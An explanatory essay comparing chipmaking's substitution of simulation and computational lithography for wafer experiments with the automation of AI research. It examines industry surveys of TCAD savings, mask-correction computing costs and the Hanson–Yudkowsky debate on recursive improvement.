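# Chipmaking's substitution of computing for physical experiments as a model for automating AI research

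## How can chipmaking's use of simulation serve as a model for automating AI research?

Chipmakers develop new manufacturing methods partly by physical experiment and partly by computation. To test a new etching recipe, an engineer can process a batch of silicon wafers and measure the result, or simulate the recipe first and process fewer wafers. Commercial software for such simulations dates from the 1980s, and chipmakers have since found more and more uses for it. They also compute the exact shapes their printing equipment needs to produce a circuit.

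People who study AI are interested in this history because AI developers are now automating parts of their own research. Chipmaking and AI research both spend heavily on experiments and scarce specialists, so both have reason to ask how much of either a computer can replace. A basic difference is that AI experiments are themselves computations, while chip experiments use up silicon and months of factory time.

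### Developing a process node

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology, such as 5 nm or 2 nm. Engineers begin each node with what they learned from the last one. They propose a change, such as a new material or a deeper etch, and test it in a wafer experiment. They process wafers under several settings and measure the resulting structures and electrical behaviour, then revise the process and run new wafers. The industry calls each round a cycle of learning.

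Hargrove, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Review of virtual wafer process modeling and metrology for advanced technology development*, estimate that each test batch of wafers takes two to three months to process, before any measurement. Semiconductor Engineering's *Semiconductor Process Development* gives three months for a whole cycle, with two months for processing the wafers and one for measuring them, changing the process and submitting new ones. The same article says that reaching production takes 8 to 12 cycles at 45 to 50 million dollars each, or 360 to 600 million in total. Some trials are smaller. A simulation vendor interviewed in Semiconductor Engineering's *Faster Time To Yield* described short cycles of one to three months, with test chips only about once a year. All of these figures come from people who sell simulation software and have an interest in making wafers look slow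 and expensive, so the costs in particular call for some caution.

If measurement, analysis and redesign took no time, the wafers would still need two months in the factory, so the three-month cycle would run only 1.5 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the principle in computer science that speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part used to take. To save more time, a chipmaker has to shorten the processing itself or go through fewer cycles, and simulation can reduce the number of cycles needed.

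### What the simulations compute

TCAD, short for technology computer-aided design, is the simulation of manufacturing steps and of the transistors they produce. In *Driving Four Decades of TCAD Innovation*, Guichard, Weinbub and colleagues describe two linked calculations at its core. Process TCAD takes the manufacturing recipe and computes the shape and composition of a transistor after each step, such as deposition, etching or heating. A modern device can require hundreds of these steps. Device TCAD takes the resulting virtual transistor and solves equations for the movement of electric charge through it, which gives the current at each voltage. Engineers can pass the results to a circuit simulator to see how a change in the recipe affects a whole circuit. In one of the paper's examples, a higher dose in a process step made a test circuit faster but increased its power use.

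Chipmakers use simulation differently as a node matures, according to *Expanding Role of Predictive TCAD in Advanced Technology Development*, a 2013 paper by Wu and Diaz of the TCAD division at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. In the exploratory stage, when there are few measurements, simulation helps a company choose among candidate materials and transistor designs. During development, it helps engineers explain experimental results and predict the effect of changes. In production, it gives them quick guidance on adjustments.

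Full physical simulation is too slow for anything much larger than a transistor. Hargrove and colleagues at the software company Coventor use a faster kind of model that builds up the geometry of larger structures. For a memory chip, they simulated 180 combinations of three etching parameters and found that the walls of a deep, narrow hole had to be steeper than 88 degrees for the etch to reach the bottom. An engineer could use such a result to rule out many settings before etching a wafer. However, they reconstructed the chip from published information to demonstrate the method, so engineers can't assume the 88-degree threshold holds in a particular factory.

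Computational lithography deals with printing circuit patterns. A lithography machine prints each layer of the circuit onto the wafer by shining light through a patterned plate, called a mask, or reflecting light off it. Diffraction and chemical effects in the light-sensitive coating blur the image. *Computational lithography*, by ASML, the Dutch maker of these machines, compares the problem to drawing a thin line with a broad watercolour brush. Chipmakers therefore deform the mask on purpose so that the distorted print matches the pattern they want. ASML says this became necessary at the 130 nm node.

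The routine form of the correction is optical proximity correction, or OPC. *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as the chip company NVIDIA and the research centre IMEC ran it. The software divides the outline of each shape into short segments and predicts the contour that the current mask would print. It measures the distance between the predicted and intended edges, proposes small movements of the segments to reduce that error, rejects any movement that would make the mask impossible to manufacture, and starts again from the new mask. The test layouts contained 1.6 billion shapes in 22 square millimetres, far too many to adjust by hand. The paper calls computational lithography by far the largest computing workload in semiconductor manufacturing.

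A more demanding method, inverse lithography, works backwards from the desired print. The computer searches for the mask that minimises ‖Z − Zₜ‖², the squared difference between the printed pattern Z and the intended pattern Zₜ, plus penalties for misplaced edges and sensitivity to process variations. *MaskOpt* (2025) gives this formulation and introduces a dataset for training AI on these problems.

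Engineers cannot rely on any of these simulators until they have calibrated it, that is, fitted its parameters to physical measurements. Default settings often miss the peculiarities of a given process, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Automate And Speed Up TCAD Calibration With Expert Modules* explains, and a model that takes too long to recalibrate adds little, because process engineers cannot wait for it. Calibration narrows the reality gap, which is the difference between what a simulation predicts and what physically happens. It does so most reliably for conditions close to those already measured.

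A model that fits old data well may still predict poorly. The semiconductor industry's own roadmap, ITRS's *Modeling and Simulation* (2009), named experimental validation as a difficulty in every area of modelling, because many physical effects act at once and engineers need well-chosen experiments to tell them apart. Simulation therefore uses wafers as well as saving them. Calibration alone takes "many rounds of experimental wafers", according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Applying Machine Learning To Accelerate TCAD Calibration*. Calibration also needs data, but predictions are most useful before the data exist. Wu and Diaz recommend starting with atomic-level calculations and using each level to calibrate a faster, coarser model above it. Even vendors say, in Semiconductor Engineering's *TCAD Based AI Models For Modern Fab Workflows*, that simulation can reduce the reliance on wafers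 but cannot eliminate it.

### AI research in the same terms

AI research has a similar cycle. A researcher has an idea, such as a different mix of training data or a change to the model's structure, and writes the code for it. In the training run, computers adjust the model's internal numbers to fit the data. The researcher then tests the trained model, compares it with a version without the change, and decides what to try next.

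The main material input to AI research is experiment compute, the computing that a laboratory spends on research runs rather than on final training runs or serving users. A small run may finish in minutes, while a very large one can take months. Researchers therefore try most ideas on small models and use the results to predict how a large run would turn out, a practice known as scale extrapolation.

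| Input | Chipmaking | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | Wafer experiments, at roughly three months per cycle | Training runs and evaluations, lasting from minutes to months |
| Computing | Predicts the results of trials and works out mask shapes | Runs the trials, and runs the AI systems that help to plan and code them |
| Skilled labour | Process, device and simulation engineers | Researchers and engineers, with AI systems taking over some of their tasks |

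Computing can replace physical trials or human judgement, and discussions of automation often confuse the two. A chipmaker that simulates 180 etching recipes and processes wafers for only a few of them has replaced physical trials. A program that reads the measurements and picks the next recipe replaces an engineer's judgement, even if the factory processes as many wafers as before. Evidence that computing has replaced one therefore doesn't show that it has replaced the other. A company could halve its test wafers but have to hire more people to build, calibrate and interpret the simulations, and Guichard and colleagues complain that such experts are hard to recruit.

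Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it cannot. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. Simulated and real wafers are substitutes up to a point, but they are also complements, because a simulator is of limited use without any measurements to calibrate it.

A chip factory, or fab, uses computing largely to avoid physical trials, whereas an AI laboratory uses it to run trials and, increasingly, to supply AI labour, meaning research work that AI systems do in place of people. This difference changes the economics in at least two ways. First, cheaper computing lowers the cost of the trial itself in AI research, but in chipmaking it lowers only the cost of the simulation, and a real wafer still costs as much and spends two months in the factory. Second, AI labour and AI experiments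 use the same stock of chips, so a laboratory has to divide its processors between running automated researchers and running the experiments those researchers design. A chipmaker does not have to give up wafers in quite this way to run a simulation.

### Earlier uses of the comparison

Chipmaking also attracts forecasters because its product feeds back into its own development. Better chips made better computers, which engineers used to design the next chips. Wu and Diaz attribute the arrival of atom-by-atom simulation partly to "vastly higher computing power", and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used NVIDIA's own processors to compute masks for a 3 nm process. Chipmaking therefore looks like a decades-old example of the kind of feedback that would occur if AI systems came to improve AI systems.

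The comparison came up in late 2008, when the economist Hanson and the AI theorist Yudkowsky debated online whether AI systems would rapidly improve themselves. Tim Tyler, who joined the surrounding discussion, argued that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was already a process of self-improvement. He thought the improvement need not come from the chip company alone, since faster chips also help the people who write the software and build the equipment that the company uses.

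Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, disagreed and proposed a thought experiment in which Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, or received sealed computers from 2018. He guessed that chips would then take perhaps nineteen or seventeen months, respectively, to double in power, instead of eighteen. The feedback was weak because computing was not what held the engineers back. It would be much stronger if the engineers themselves ran on the chips. If y is the thinking time the researchers have accumulated by calendar time t, computer speed grows as eʸ, and the researchers think at the speed of their computers, then dy/dt = eʸ. The solution, y = −ln(C − t), goes to infinity at a finite date C. If the first doubling takes eighteen months, the next takes nine and the one after that four and a half, and the whole series adds up to three years. Yudkowsky intended this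 as an illustration of how much depends on whether researchers merely use computers or run on them, not as a forecast.

He had also invited correction from anyone at Intel, and a former employee whom the other commenters call Jed replied. Jed had spent two years in process engineering there and thought the guess was far too low for chip design. Design depends on physically realistic simulation, so he expected a design cycle to shorten almost in proportion to the computing available. He was much more cautious about process development, which requires many physical experiments, most of which would not go any faster. To be conservative, he assumed that extra computing would not speed it up at all. These are one engineer's estimates, and he did not base that last assumption on measurements. The distinction is still useful for AI research, which doesn't have to wait for wafers to be made and so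 resembles design more than process development, although its experiments need the computing too.

Hanson objected more generally that a loop in which each factor encourages the next need not produce accelerating growth, and that Yudkowsky's equation left out elements that even simple growth models usually include. He took an "outside view," extrapolating from earlier transitions in the world economy, such as the shifts to farming and industry, instead of reasoning about how research works internally.

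Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) attributed the doubling of chip performance to engineers' work rather than the passage of time, so that faster engineers should produce faster doublings, even if the three-year sum is naive. He also considered the objection that fast thinkers would end up waiting for slow instruments. Most laboratories close at night, which suggested to him that the researchers' thinking is the limit, whereas astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their apparatus. Fabs and AI computing clusters both run day and night, so by this test their equipment is the limit. But the test is rough, because the owner of very expensive equipment will keep it busy whether or not it is the bottleneck. Yudkowsky replied to the objection that investment would flow towards faster instruments once they became the constraint, but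 he granted that building instruments takes much longer than rewriting an algorithm.

For that reason he no longer expected chip progress to matter much. An AI system would improve its algorithms or spread to more existing hardware rather than wait for a new generation of chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, similarly separates a feedback loop in AI software from one in chip technology. Chipmaking's long waits for wafers belong to the second loop. The comparable constraint in the software loop, if there is one, would be the compute needed for experiments.

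## How many wafer experiments did process simulation replace?

Engineers who used simulation software (TCAD) estimated in a survey in May and June 2008 that, where it worked well, it saved a little over a quarter of test wafers. The survey's organisers were preparing the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), in which the industry set out what future process nodes would require. They excluded people who develop TCAD software. 佐藤, 青木 and colleagues (2009), in *モデリング＆シミュレーションの現状と経済的効果*, counted 141 responses, 63 from eight Japanese chip companies and 78 from Europe, the United States, South Korea and Taiwan.

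Respondents recalled cases in which simulation had helped and estimated that it had saved, on average, 27% of development cost and 30% of development time. They expected these savings to reach 37% and 39% by 2012. *モデリング＆シミュレーション* (2008), by the roadmap committee of JEITA, Japan's electronics industry association, reports that Japanese respondents also put the reduction in test wafers and in experimental runs at 27 to 28% each, so companies still needed more than 70% of them.

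An earlier, smaller survey gave similar results. Between December 2002 and January 2003, 和田, 西 and colleagues (2003), in *M&S技術の現状とその経済効果*, questioned 74 engineers and managers at ten Japanese makers of chips and chipmaking equipment. Nearly all had at least six years' experience. In their successful cases, simulation had cut the number of process conditions they tested by 34%, the number of wafer batches by 30% and development time by 26%. It is plausible that time fell the least, because engineers can test several conditions in one batch, so dropping a condition doesn't always save a batch, and the factory can process several batches at once, so dropping a batch doesn't always shorten development. But the gaps are only a few percentage points, and each average may come from a different group of respondents.

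| Average saving in successful cases | Japan, 2002 | Japan, 2008 | All regions, 2008 | All regions, expected for 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development time | 26% | 27% | 30% | 39% |
| Development cost | – | 26% | 27% | 37% |
| Process conditions tested | 34% | – | – | – |
| Batches of test wafers | 30% | – | – | – |
| Test wafers and experimental runs | – | 27–28% | – | – |

The savings for a whole process node can only be estimated roughly. A trade-press estimate puts development at 8 to 12 wafer cycles per node, at a total cost of 360 to 600 million dollars. If every part of a node went as well as the respondents' success stories, a 27% cost saving would come to between 97 and 162 million dollars, and a 30% time saving would cut ten three-month cycles to seven, making development about 1.4 times as fast. These figures probably overstate what a typical node gained, because they combine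 the vendors' cost estimate with savings that engineers reported for their best cases.

### How far to trust the averages

The main weakness of these figures is that they describe the best cases, in which simulation did produce a saving, and not the average effect of using TCAD. The Japanese committee said this itself a year after the survey, in JEITA's *モデリング＆シミュレーション* (2009). The overall saving depends on how much of the work the successes covered. If they covered half of a company's development spending and simulation saved nothing on the other half, the overall saving would be 13.5% instead of 27%. Of the 74 respondents to the 2002 survey, 38 could point to a recent example of a success close to their own work and another 20 knew of several. Most engineers had evidently come across a success, but these counts don't show what share of projects benefited.

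The figures are also opinions, because measuring a saving requires knowing what development would have required without simulation, and a company develops each node only once. 和田 and colleagues acknowledged that they could not strictly compare development with and without simulation, because nobody could set up the same situation twice. An engineer who says that simulation saved 30% of the batches is comparing the number the factory ran with an estimate of how many it would have run without simulation.

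The survey question about cost was also imprecise. Respondents were asked by roughly what percentage modelling and simulation had reduced development costs, but the question, as quoted in the 2009 edition of the ITRS, didn't specify whether to subtract the price of the software or the salaries of the engineers who ran it. A respondent who considered only wafers would have given a higher figure than one who considered the whole budget.

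The roadmap defended the results by pointing out that two sets of questionnaires, collected through different channels, gave much the same averages. This agreement makes it less likely that the result was an accident of who replied, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the respondents share, such as remembering impressive cases better than disappointing ones. The roadmap also suggested that the averages might be too low, because existing projects had not used simulation fully and some respondents knew little about how to use it properly. That is a fair argument about what simulation could have saved, but the survey was about what it had saved. There was also an incentive to report large savings, because the roadmap appealed for more research funding and said that a clearer cost benefit should help to secure it.

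The 27% figure is probably higher than the average saving across all development work. It is still more useful than a vendor's case study, because it comes from users at many companies and the organisers published how they obtained it.

### The 40% target

Older editions of the roadmap contain a higher figure, but it was a goal, not a result. The 2005 ITRS lists a target reduction in development cost due to TCAD of 35% for 2005 and 40% for every year from 2006 to 2013. The accompanying text bases these targets on the Japanese survey of 2002, but none of the averages in that survey reached 40%.

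Around 2000, according to JEITA, the Japanese members wanted the roadmap to include a figure for the economic benefit of TCAD to make its purpose clear. The other members refused because no data supported such a figure. The Japanese committee then ran a survey, and a cost target went into the roadmap. But the slides in which 和田 and colleagues explain why they did the survey already show a roadmap table with cost targets of 25% and 35%. The industry seems to have set a target before measuring the benefit, and to have found support for it in the survey afterwards.

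The 40% figure did not change from 2003 until the 2008 revision, when the committee replaced it with the new survey's averages. The 2009 ITRS warns that the figure's meaning changed at the same time. It had previously measured the saving that was possible if companies used TCAD appropriately, but now it measured savings in past cases. The drop from 40% to 27% therefore doesn't show that simulation had become less useful.

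The text of the 2009 roadmap gives a third pair of numbers, 30% for cost and 32% for time, as the survey average. This looks like a mistake, because the committee interpolated linearly between the 2008 averages and the 2012 expectations, and its values for 2009, 29.5% and 32.25%, round to the same pair. The 2011 ITRS repeats the pair and still relies on the 2008 survey, so it cannot show whether the improvement that users expected by 2012 happened.

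### Why the saving did not grow

JEITA compared the two Japanese surveys and concluded that the saving from simulation had stayed flat for six years. The comparison is sound for development time, where the saving was 26% in 2002 and 27% in 2008. It is weaker for cost. JEITA compared a 26% cost saving in 2008 with a 30% figure from 2002, but in the original slides that 30% is the reduction in wafer batches, and the slides give no average for total cost. A better match for the 30% is the 27 to 28% fall in test wafers and runs in 2008, which also suggests little change.

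The committee attributed the constant percentage saving to simulation improving at about the same rate as transistors became harder to develop. It added that the saving in money should have grown, because the development cost of each product was rising. Total spending can still rise under these conditions. Suppose that developing a product without simulation would cost 100 in one generation and 200 in a later one. With a constant saving of 27%, the company saves 27 and then 54, but its spending rises from 73 to 146. To hold spending at 73, simulation would have to save 63.5% of the later cost. Even the 37% that users expected by 2012 would reduce the later cost only to 126. An improvement from 27% to 37% would offset a 16% rise in the underlying cost.

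The roadmap's own requirements fit this explanation. The 2005 ITRS keeps its goal for cost reduction at 40% from 2006 to 2013 and lists many accuracy requirements that simulators must meet to achieve it. Over those years, the permitted error in predicting the width of a printed line falls from 0.8 to 0.4 nanometres, and the algorithms for three-dimensional simulation have to become about eleven times faster. The roadmap thus implies that simulation would need large improvements just to keep reducing costs by the same percentage.

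Wu and Diaz's account of the period also supports this. For about three decades, chipmakers had made transistors faster mainly by shrinking them and lowering the voltage. When that stopped working in the early 2000s, they began to strain the silicon crystal, replaced the materials of the gate that switches the transistor, and later moved to transistors shaped like upright fins. Each change involved physics that existing simulators did not cover. Strain, for example, required three-dimensional calculations even for flat transistors, and in some cases simulations of individual atoms.

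None of this proves the committee right. Two surveys of different people could produce similar averages by coincidence, and "about 30%" is the kind of answer people give when they remember that something helped a lot but have no exact figure. Simulation may also have fallen short simply for lack of money, which the 2009 and 2011 roadmaps both give as the reason researchers missed earlier modelling targets.

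If the explanation is correct, it matters for forecasts about AI research, because a tool that saves 27% of the work today may not save more as it improves, and total costs may not fall. In chipmaking, the tool improved while the work became harder, and companies used the savings to attempt nodes they might not otherwise have afforded. Whether AI research becomes harder at a similar rate is a separate empirical question that the chip surveys cannot settle.

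### Choosing which wafers to process

Few of the Japanese users in 2008 regarded replacing experiments as the main purpose of simulation. When they chose the three things they most wanted from it, replacing experiments received 10% of the answers, compared with 19% for finding the causes of defects and poor yield and 15% for shortening the development of new technology. Fewer experiments may be one way to shorten development, so the categories overlap. When asked where simulation had made its most impressive contributions, users most often named next-generation technology (22% of answers), followed by derivative products and optimisation (19% each) and understanding physical phenomena (16%).

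In practice, simulation mostly helped engineers decide which wafers to process. Wu and Diaz describe the problem that TSMC and its competitors faced with new gate materials. Engineers had to choose an insulator and a metal that together would leak little current, let charge move quickly through the transistor and switch it at the right voltage. There were far too many combinations to make them all, so Wu and Diaz saw an opportunity to save a great deal of time and money by screening candidates in simulation first.

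One of their examples shows how accurate such a screen has to be. Researchers calculated, from the positions of the atoms, how adding aluminium and other elements between two layers of insulator would shift the energy levels there. The calculated shifts rose together with the voltages measured on real devices, which is enough for screening even if the calculation doesn't reproduce the voltages exactly. If a simulation ranks ten materials in roughly the right order, a company can drop the worst seven, even if all the predicted voltages are somewhat off. The company still has to measure the actual voltage on wafers before it releases the chosen material for production.

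An example from the 2002 survey followed the same sequence. Engineers had an idea for a memory cell that stores a bit in a single transistor. They simulated the cell to check that it could be written and read, which also revealed some of its problems. They then still built a test device and confirmed that it worked, though simulation may have spared them some unsuccessful prototypes.

For quick guidance in production, Wu and Diaz suggest fitting a simple formula to both simulation results and wafer measurements. The measurements tie the formula to the actual factory, and the simulations cover settings that nobody has tried.

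For these reasons, the number of simulations a company runs is a poor guide to the number of wafers it saves. The Coventor engineers who simulated 180 combinations of etching settings would hardly have processed a batch of wafers for each one. Some simulations have no physical counterpart. To find out how sensitive a transistor is to tiny variations, an engineer can move one edge by a nanometre in the simulator and leave everything else alone. The 2005 ITRS describes the equivalent physical experiment as very difficult and expensive at best, and in most cases impossible, because nobody can deliberately produce such a precise variation. These simulations give engineers valuable knowledge they would otherwise lack, but they do not reduce the number of test wafers.

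### Why wafers remained necessary

The strongest limit on replacing wafers was calibration, which chipmakers had to repeat with new measurements for every technology generation. The accuracy figures in the 2009 ITRS apply only after engineers have calibrated the simulator to a particular generation, since each one brings new materials, processing conditions and dopants (the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties).

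Calibration can also go wrong when there are plenty of data. A process simulator has many parameters, and the software that fits them may settle on a combination that is better than any similar one but far from the best. In other cases, very different explanations fit the measurements equally well. For instance, engineers cannot easily observe how dopants are distributed inside a transistor, so they try to infer the distribution from its electrical behaviour. The roadmap cautions that a solution found this way may be one of millions that would match the same data. Only further experiments can tell them apart, which is one reason the roadmap describes validation as so difficult.

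In the 2002 survey, users rated calibration as the most important step towards getting more out of simulation. In 2008 the Japanese respondents could each name up to three disappointments, and 39% of their complaints were about unnatural results, meaning output that did not look physically right. Another 18% were about complicated input formats, 11% about awkward operation and 11% about models that were hard to understand. Better software and training could deal with most of the other complaints, but unnatural results require more accurate models, and 佐藤 and colleagues included calibration in the remedy. Engineers who have seen a simulator produce implausible results have good reason to check its plausible results on a wafer too.

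Simulators could not predict some of the quantities that engineers needed. One was the slight roughness of the edges of printed lines, which at small sizes makes supposedly identical transistors behave differently. JEITA explained in 2008 that, given the amount of roughness, a calibrated simulator could generate many random transistors and calculate how much their switching voltages would vary. Engineers could also run the calculation backwards to find how much roughness a design would tolerate. But because the simulator could not predict how rough the edges would be, engineers could not use it to find ways to make them smoother. That would have required simulating the light-sensitive coating at the level of its materials, which was still a research topic, so engineers had to vary the coating and the processing on real wafers and measure the edges.

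The largest gap in simulation was in how manufacturing steps affect one another. According to the 2009 ITRS, much of the time and cost of developing a technology goes into integration, which means making all the steps work together, rather than into perfecting each step. Commercial simulators could not yet combine three-dimensional simulations of printing, etching, deposition and polishing with each other and with a simulation of the finished transistor. Simulating a whole chip in the same detail as a transistor was impractical, because a single transistor needed about 100,000 calculation points and a whole chip would have needed about 100 trillion. Geometric models such as Coventor's can follow a structure through many steps, but they leave out much of the physics, so engineers still need wafer experiments to discover interactions that depend on the omitted effects.

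## What did computational lithography substitute computing for?

Computational lithography takes far more computing than TCAD, but it probably saves fewer experiments. TCAD saves experiments by predicting their results. Mask correction instead produces the mask patterns the factory needs, and a chipmaker has to compute new ones for every chip design. Nobody did most of this work before computers could. It mainly replaced equipment, because better masks let chipmakers print finer patterns with machines they already owned.

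### One round of correction

Each round of OPC predicts the print, compares it with the target and moves the edges of the mask. In the version that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe, the brightness of the image on the wafer is

I = Σ λₖ |O ⊗ Φₖ|²

Here O describes the light as it leaves the mask, each Φₖ is one way the machine's optics blur that light, and λₖ is the weight of its contribution. The software blurs the image again to account for the chemistry of the light-sensitive coating, then draws the printed edge where the result crosses a fixed threshold.

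The software decides how far to move a mask edge by estimating how far the printed edge will move in response. Suppose an edge prints 2 nanometres too far out, and the printed edge moves 2 nanometres for every nanometre the mask edge moves. Moving the mask edge in by 1 nanometre should then correct the error. But the move also changes the light falling on neighbouring shapes, whose edges are moving too, so the software has to recompute the whole image. The masks that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used to train an AI model had each gone through 16 rounds of correction.

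An engineer working nonstop and spending one second on each of the 1.6 billion shapes in the test layouts would need about 50 years for one round and 800 years for all 16. Experimenting would be no easier, since every round would require a new mask, a printed wafer and measurements of billions of edges. To check the finished masks, the team took 7,350 electron microscope images and extracted about 1.5 million measurements, less than one for every thousand shapes.

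Around 1990, engineers adjusted parts of a design by hand, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. They also used fixed rules, such as widening the end of a line into a hammerhead so that it would not print too short. Trouiller (2006) explains that fixed rules failed for features below about 150 nanometres because the rules for a logic chip became too complicated to write. Automatic correction therefore replaced some human work, but that work was only a tiny fraction of what the computers now do.

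### Correction in place of new machines

The smallest feature that a lithography machine can print is roughly

R = k₁ λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. The factor k₁ covers everything else, including the mask, the illumination and the coating. To print smaller features, a chipmaker can buy a machine with a shorter wavelength or a larger aperture, or it can keep its machine and lower k₁. With 193-nanometre light and an aperture of 1.2, lowering k₁ from 0.5 to 0.35 reduces the smallest feature from 80 to 56 nanometres. The image becomes more distorted as k₁ falls, so the mask needs more correction.

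Computing can replace better optics only down to a k₁ of 0.25, below which no mask can print dense, evenly spaced lines in a single exposure. To print finer lines, a chipmaker has to buy a better machine or split the pattern between two or more masks and expose the wafer once for each. The second option, multiple patterning, adds steps and cost to every wafer.

Buehler-Garcia (2026) argued in a plenary talk, *Scaling Computational Lithography with GPUs & AI*, that each advance in correction, from simple rules to simulation to inverse lithography, "buys another node" at a fraction of the cost of multiple patterning or new machines. He is a senior vice president at Synopsys, which sells correction software, so he had a commercial interest in saying this, but chipmakers have acted on the same reasoning.

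In the late 2000s, IBM turned to computing as a substitute for new exposure machines. *Computational scaling* (Strenski, 2009) recounts that the industry had bought new machines at intervals for nearly three decades, and that until 2007 these had allowed features to shrink by about 10% a year. The next generation was late, so IBM planned to reach the 22 nm node with existing machines by optimising the mask and the light source together and by relying more on simulation. New Electronics' *IBM tackles 22nm challenges* describes the joint optimisation as a way to minimise double patterning. Across the industry, however, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that chipmakers relied increasingly on double, triple and even quadruple patterning from around that node.

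Something similar is happening with the newest machines, called High-NA because of their larger aperture. They cost 400 million dollars each, about twice as much as the previous generation. In April 2026, TSMC planned to keep using its older machines for all the technologies it was presenting, according to Reuters' *TSMC Squeezes Smaller, Faster Chips from Old ASML Gear*. TSMC's deputy co-chief operations officer credited the company's research and development, without singling out mask correction. Techzine's *ASML gets TSMC and Samsung excited about High-NA EUV* reports that by September TSMC intended to start mass production with High-NA machines in 2030, two years after Samsung. TSMC has therefore postponed the purchase, which saves less than avoiding it.

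The experiment by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues isolates computing's contribution better, because they used the same type of machine throughout. They printed very fine wiring in a single exposure, once with conventionally corrected masks and once with masks that software had also corrected for focus errors. With the second set of masks, the pattern printed properly over a focus range of 80 nanometres, up from 59. A factory can use that extra tolerance to print a difficult layer reliably without a new machine or a second exposure.

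But some of the gains from computing depended on new equipment. Inverse lithography tends to produce curved shapes, and according to IMEC's *Bringing chip patterns onto a wafer*, mask makers could not write such complicated shapes until they had machines with many electron beams. Curved masks then helped memory makers keep using older 193-nanometre machines. In a comparison in Vidal-Russell's *Curvilinear masks extend lithography options for advanced node memory roadmaps* (2024), they made the size of printed features 10% more uniform than equivalent masks with straight edges did. Chipmakers thus got more use out of their lithography machines by buying better mask writers as well as more computing.

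### Measurements for the models

Correction also depends on physical measurements, because an error in the model carries over into the mask. The optics follow well-understood physics, but engineers have to fit the model of the coating's behaviour to real prints. Semiconductor Digest's *OPC model separability speeds computational lithography* (2008), by engineers at ASML and its subsidiary Brion, describes the procedure for the 45 nm node. Exposing the test wafers could take less than an hour. Taking many thousands of microscope measurements and removing the bad data then took weeks or months, while the computer could fit the model in days.

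The engineers proposed to reduce this work by modelling the optics and the coating separately, so that if only the optical settings changed, they could replace the optical model and keep the coating model. They fitted a model to one setting, with a typical error of 0.95 nanometres, and used it to predict prints at four other settings without new wafer data. The errors at those settings were between 0.96 and 1.28 nanometres. Computing replaced measurements here, but only for the same coating process, and the engineers were testing their own company's product.

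As with TCAD, each new node requires new calibration. Buehler-Garcia lists the effects that modellers have had to add over the years, such as mask thickness, stray light and random variation, and each node adds effects to the list without removing any. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calibrated their model for one type of ASML machine, both in and out of focus. Even within a node, many changes to the manufacturing process force engineers to revise the correction.

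### The computing bill

A typical set of masks for one chip can take 30 million or more hours of CPU time, according to NVIDIA (2024), which sells the graphics processors (GPUs) that compete with CPUs for this work. Finishing that in a week would take about 180,000 CPUs running continuously. NVIDIA puts the total at tens of billions of CPU hours a year. *TSMC and NVIDIA Transform Semiconductor Manufacturing With Accelerated Computing* (Singh) specifies that the leading-edge foundries, which manufacture the most advanced chips for other companies, use this much.

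Another industry estimate is similar. Semiconductor Engineering's *Speeding Up Computational Lithography With The Power And Parallelism Of GPUs* reports that a single mask made by inverse lithography can occupy more than 10,000 CPU cores for several days. At three days each, about 40 such masks would use 30 million core hours. The comparison is rough because a CPU contains many cores and NVIDIA doesn't define its unit.

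The computing needed for lithography has grown greatly from node to node. Buehler-Garcia's talk included a chart of computing time per square millimetre of chip, from the 28 nm node to 2 nm and beyond, on a logarithmic axis running from 1 to 100,000. The chart suggests growth of several orders of magnitude, but it is only a vendor's estimate. Because it measures time per square millimetre, it also leaves out the growing area of AI chips, which adds to the total.

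An older example shows how efficiency and workload grew together. Word and Zhang (2010), of the software company Mentor Graphics, estimated that the computing needed for OPC would grow a thousandfold between the 65 nm and 22 nm nodes if nobody improved the methods. A chipmaker that had used 200 CPUs would need 200,000 to finish in the same time. Programmers then found a faster way to calculate dense patterns, by dividing the chip into frames and computing each frame as a whole instead of point by point. Together with faster processors and other software improvements, this offset the growth by a factor of more than 100, so the running time at 22 nm was just under ten times that at 65 nm.

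### What the cuLitho figures measure

cuLitho is NVIDIA's software for running mask correction on GPUs. In 2024 NVIDIA announced that TSMC was putting it into production, and that 350 GPU systems could now replace 40,000 CPU systems. In June 2026 NVIDIA (2026) reported a much smaller benefit at TSMC, a 20–50% improvement in "cost effectiveness or cycle time". These figures don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different things.

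The 2024 figure compares how many machines are needed for the same work. It is a poor measure of cost because a GPU system is much larger and more expensive than a CPU system. In an earlier version of the claim, reported in AnandTech's *NVIDIA's cuLitho to Speed Up Computational Lithography for 2nm and Beyond*, 500 systems containing 4,000 GPUs replaced the 40,000 CPU systems. Each GPU system replaced 80 CPU systems, but power consumption fell only sevenfold, from 35 to 5 megawatts.

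Mukhopadhyay and colleagues later made a fuller estimate for a hypothetical factory that corrects 30 full-size layers a day. Using the 57-fold speedup from their own tests, they calculated that 353 GPU systems could do the work of 40,690 CPU servers, but that the cost of computing each layer would fall by a factor of only 5.7. The saving may be smaller for other workloads, since Buehler-Garcia equates one GPU system with just 20 CPU systems and claims that power use halves.

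The 2026 figure of "20–50%" compares cuLitho with CPU-based lithography at the same cost of ownership. It could mean that TSMC gets 1.2 to 1.5 times as much work done for the same money, or that the work takes 20–50% less time, which would make it 1.25 to 2 times as fast. NVIDIA doesn't say which, or which part of TSMC's work it measured.

| Figure | What it compares | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 45 to nearly 60 times faster (NVIDIA, 2024) | Running time of a correction job | Tests on workflows shared with TSMC and Synopsys |
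| 350 systems for 40,000 (NVIDIA, 2024) | Number of machines for the same work | NVIDIA's estimate |
| 5.7 times cheaper per layer (Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) | Cost of computing alone | Model of an imaginary factory |
| 20–50% better (NVIDIA, June 2026) | Cost-effectiveness or cycle time at equal cost of ownership | Reported use at TSMC |

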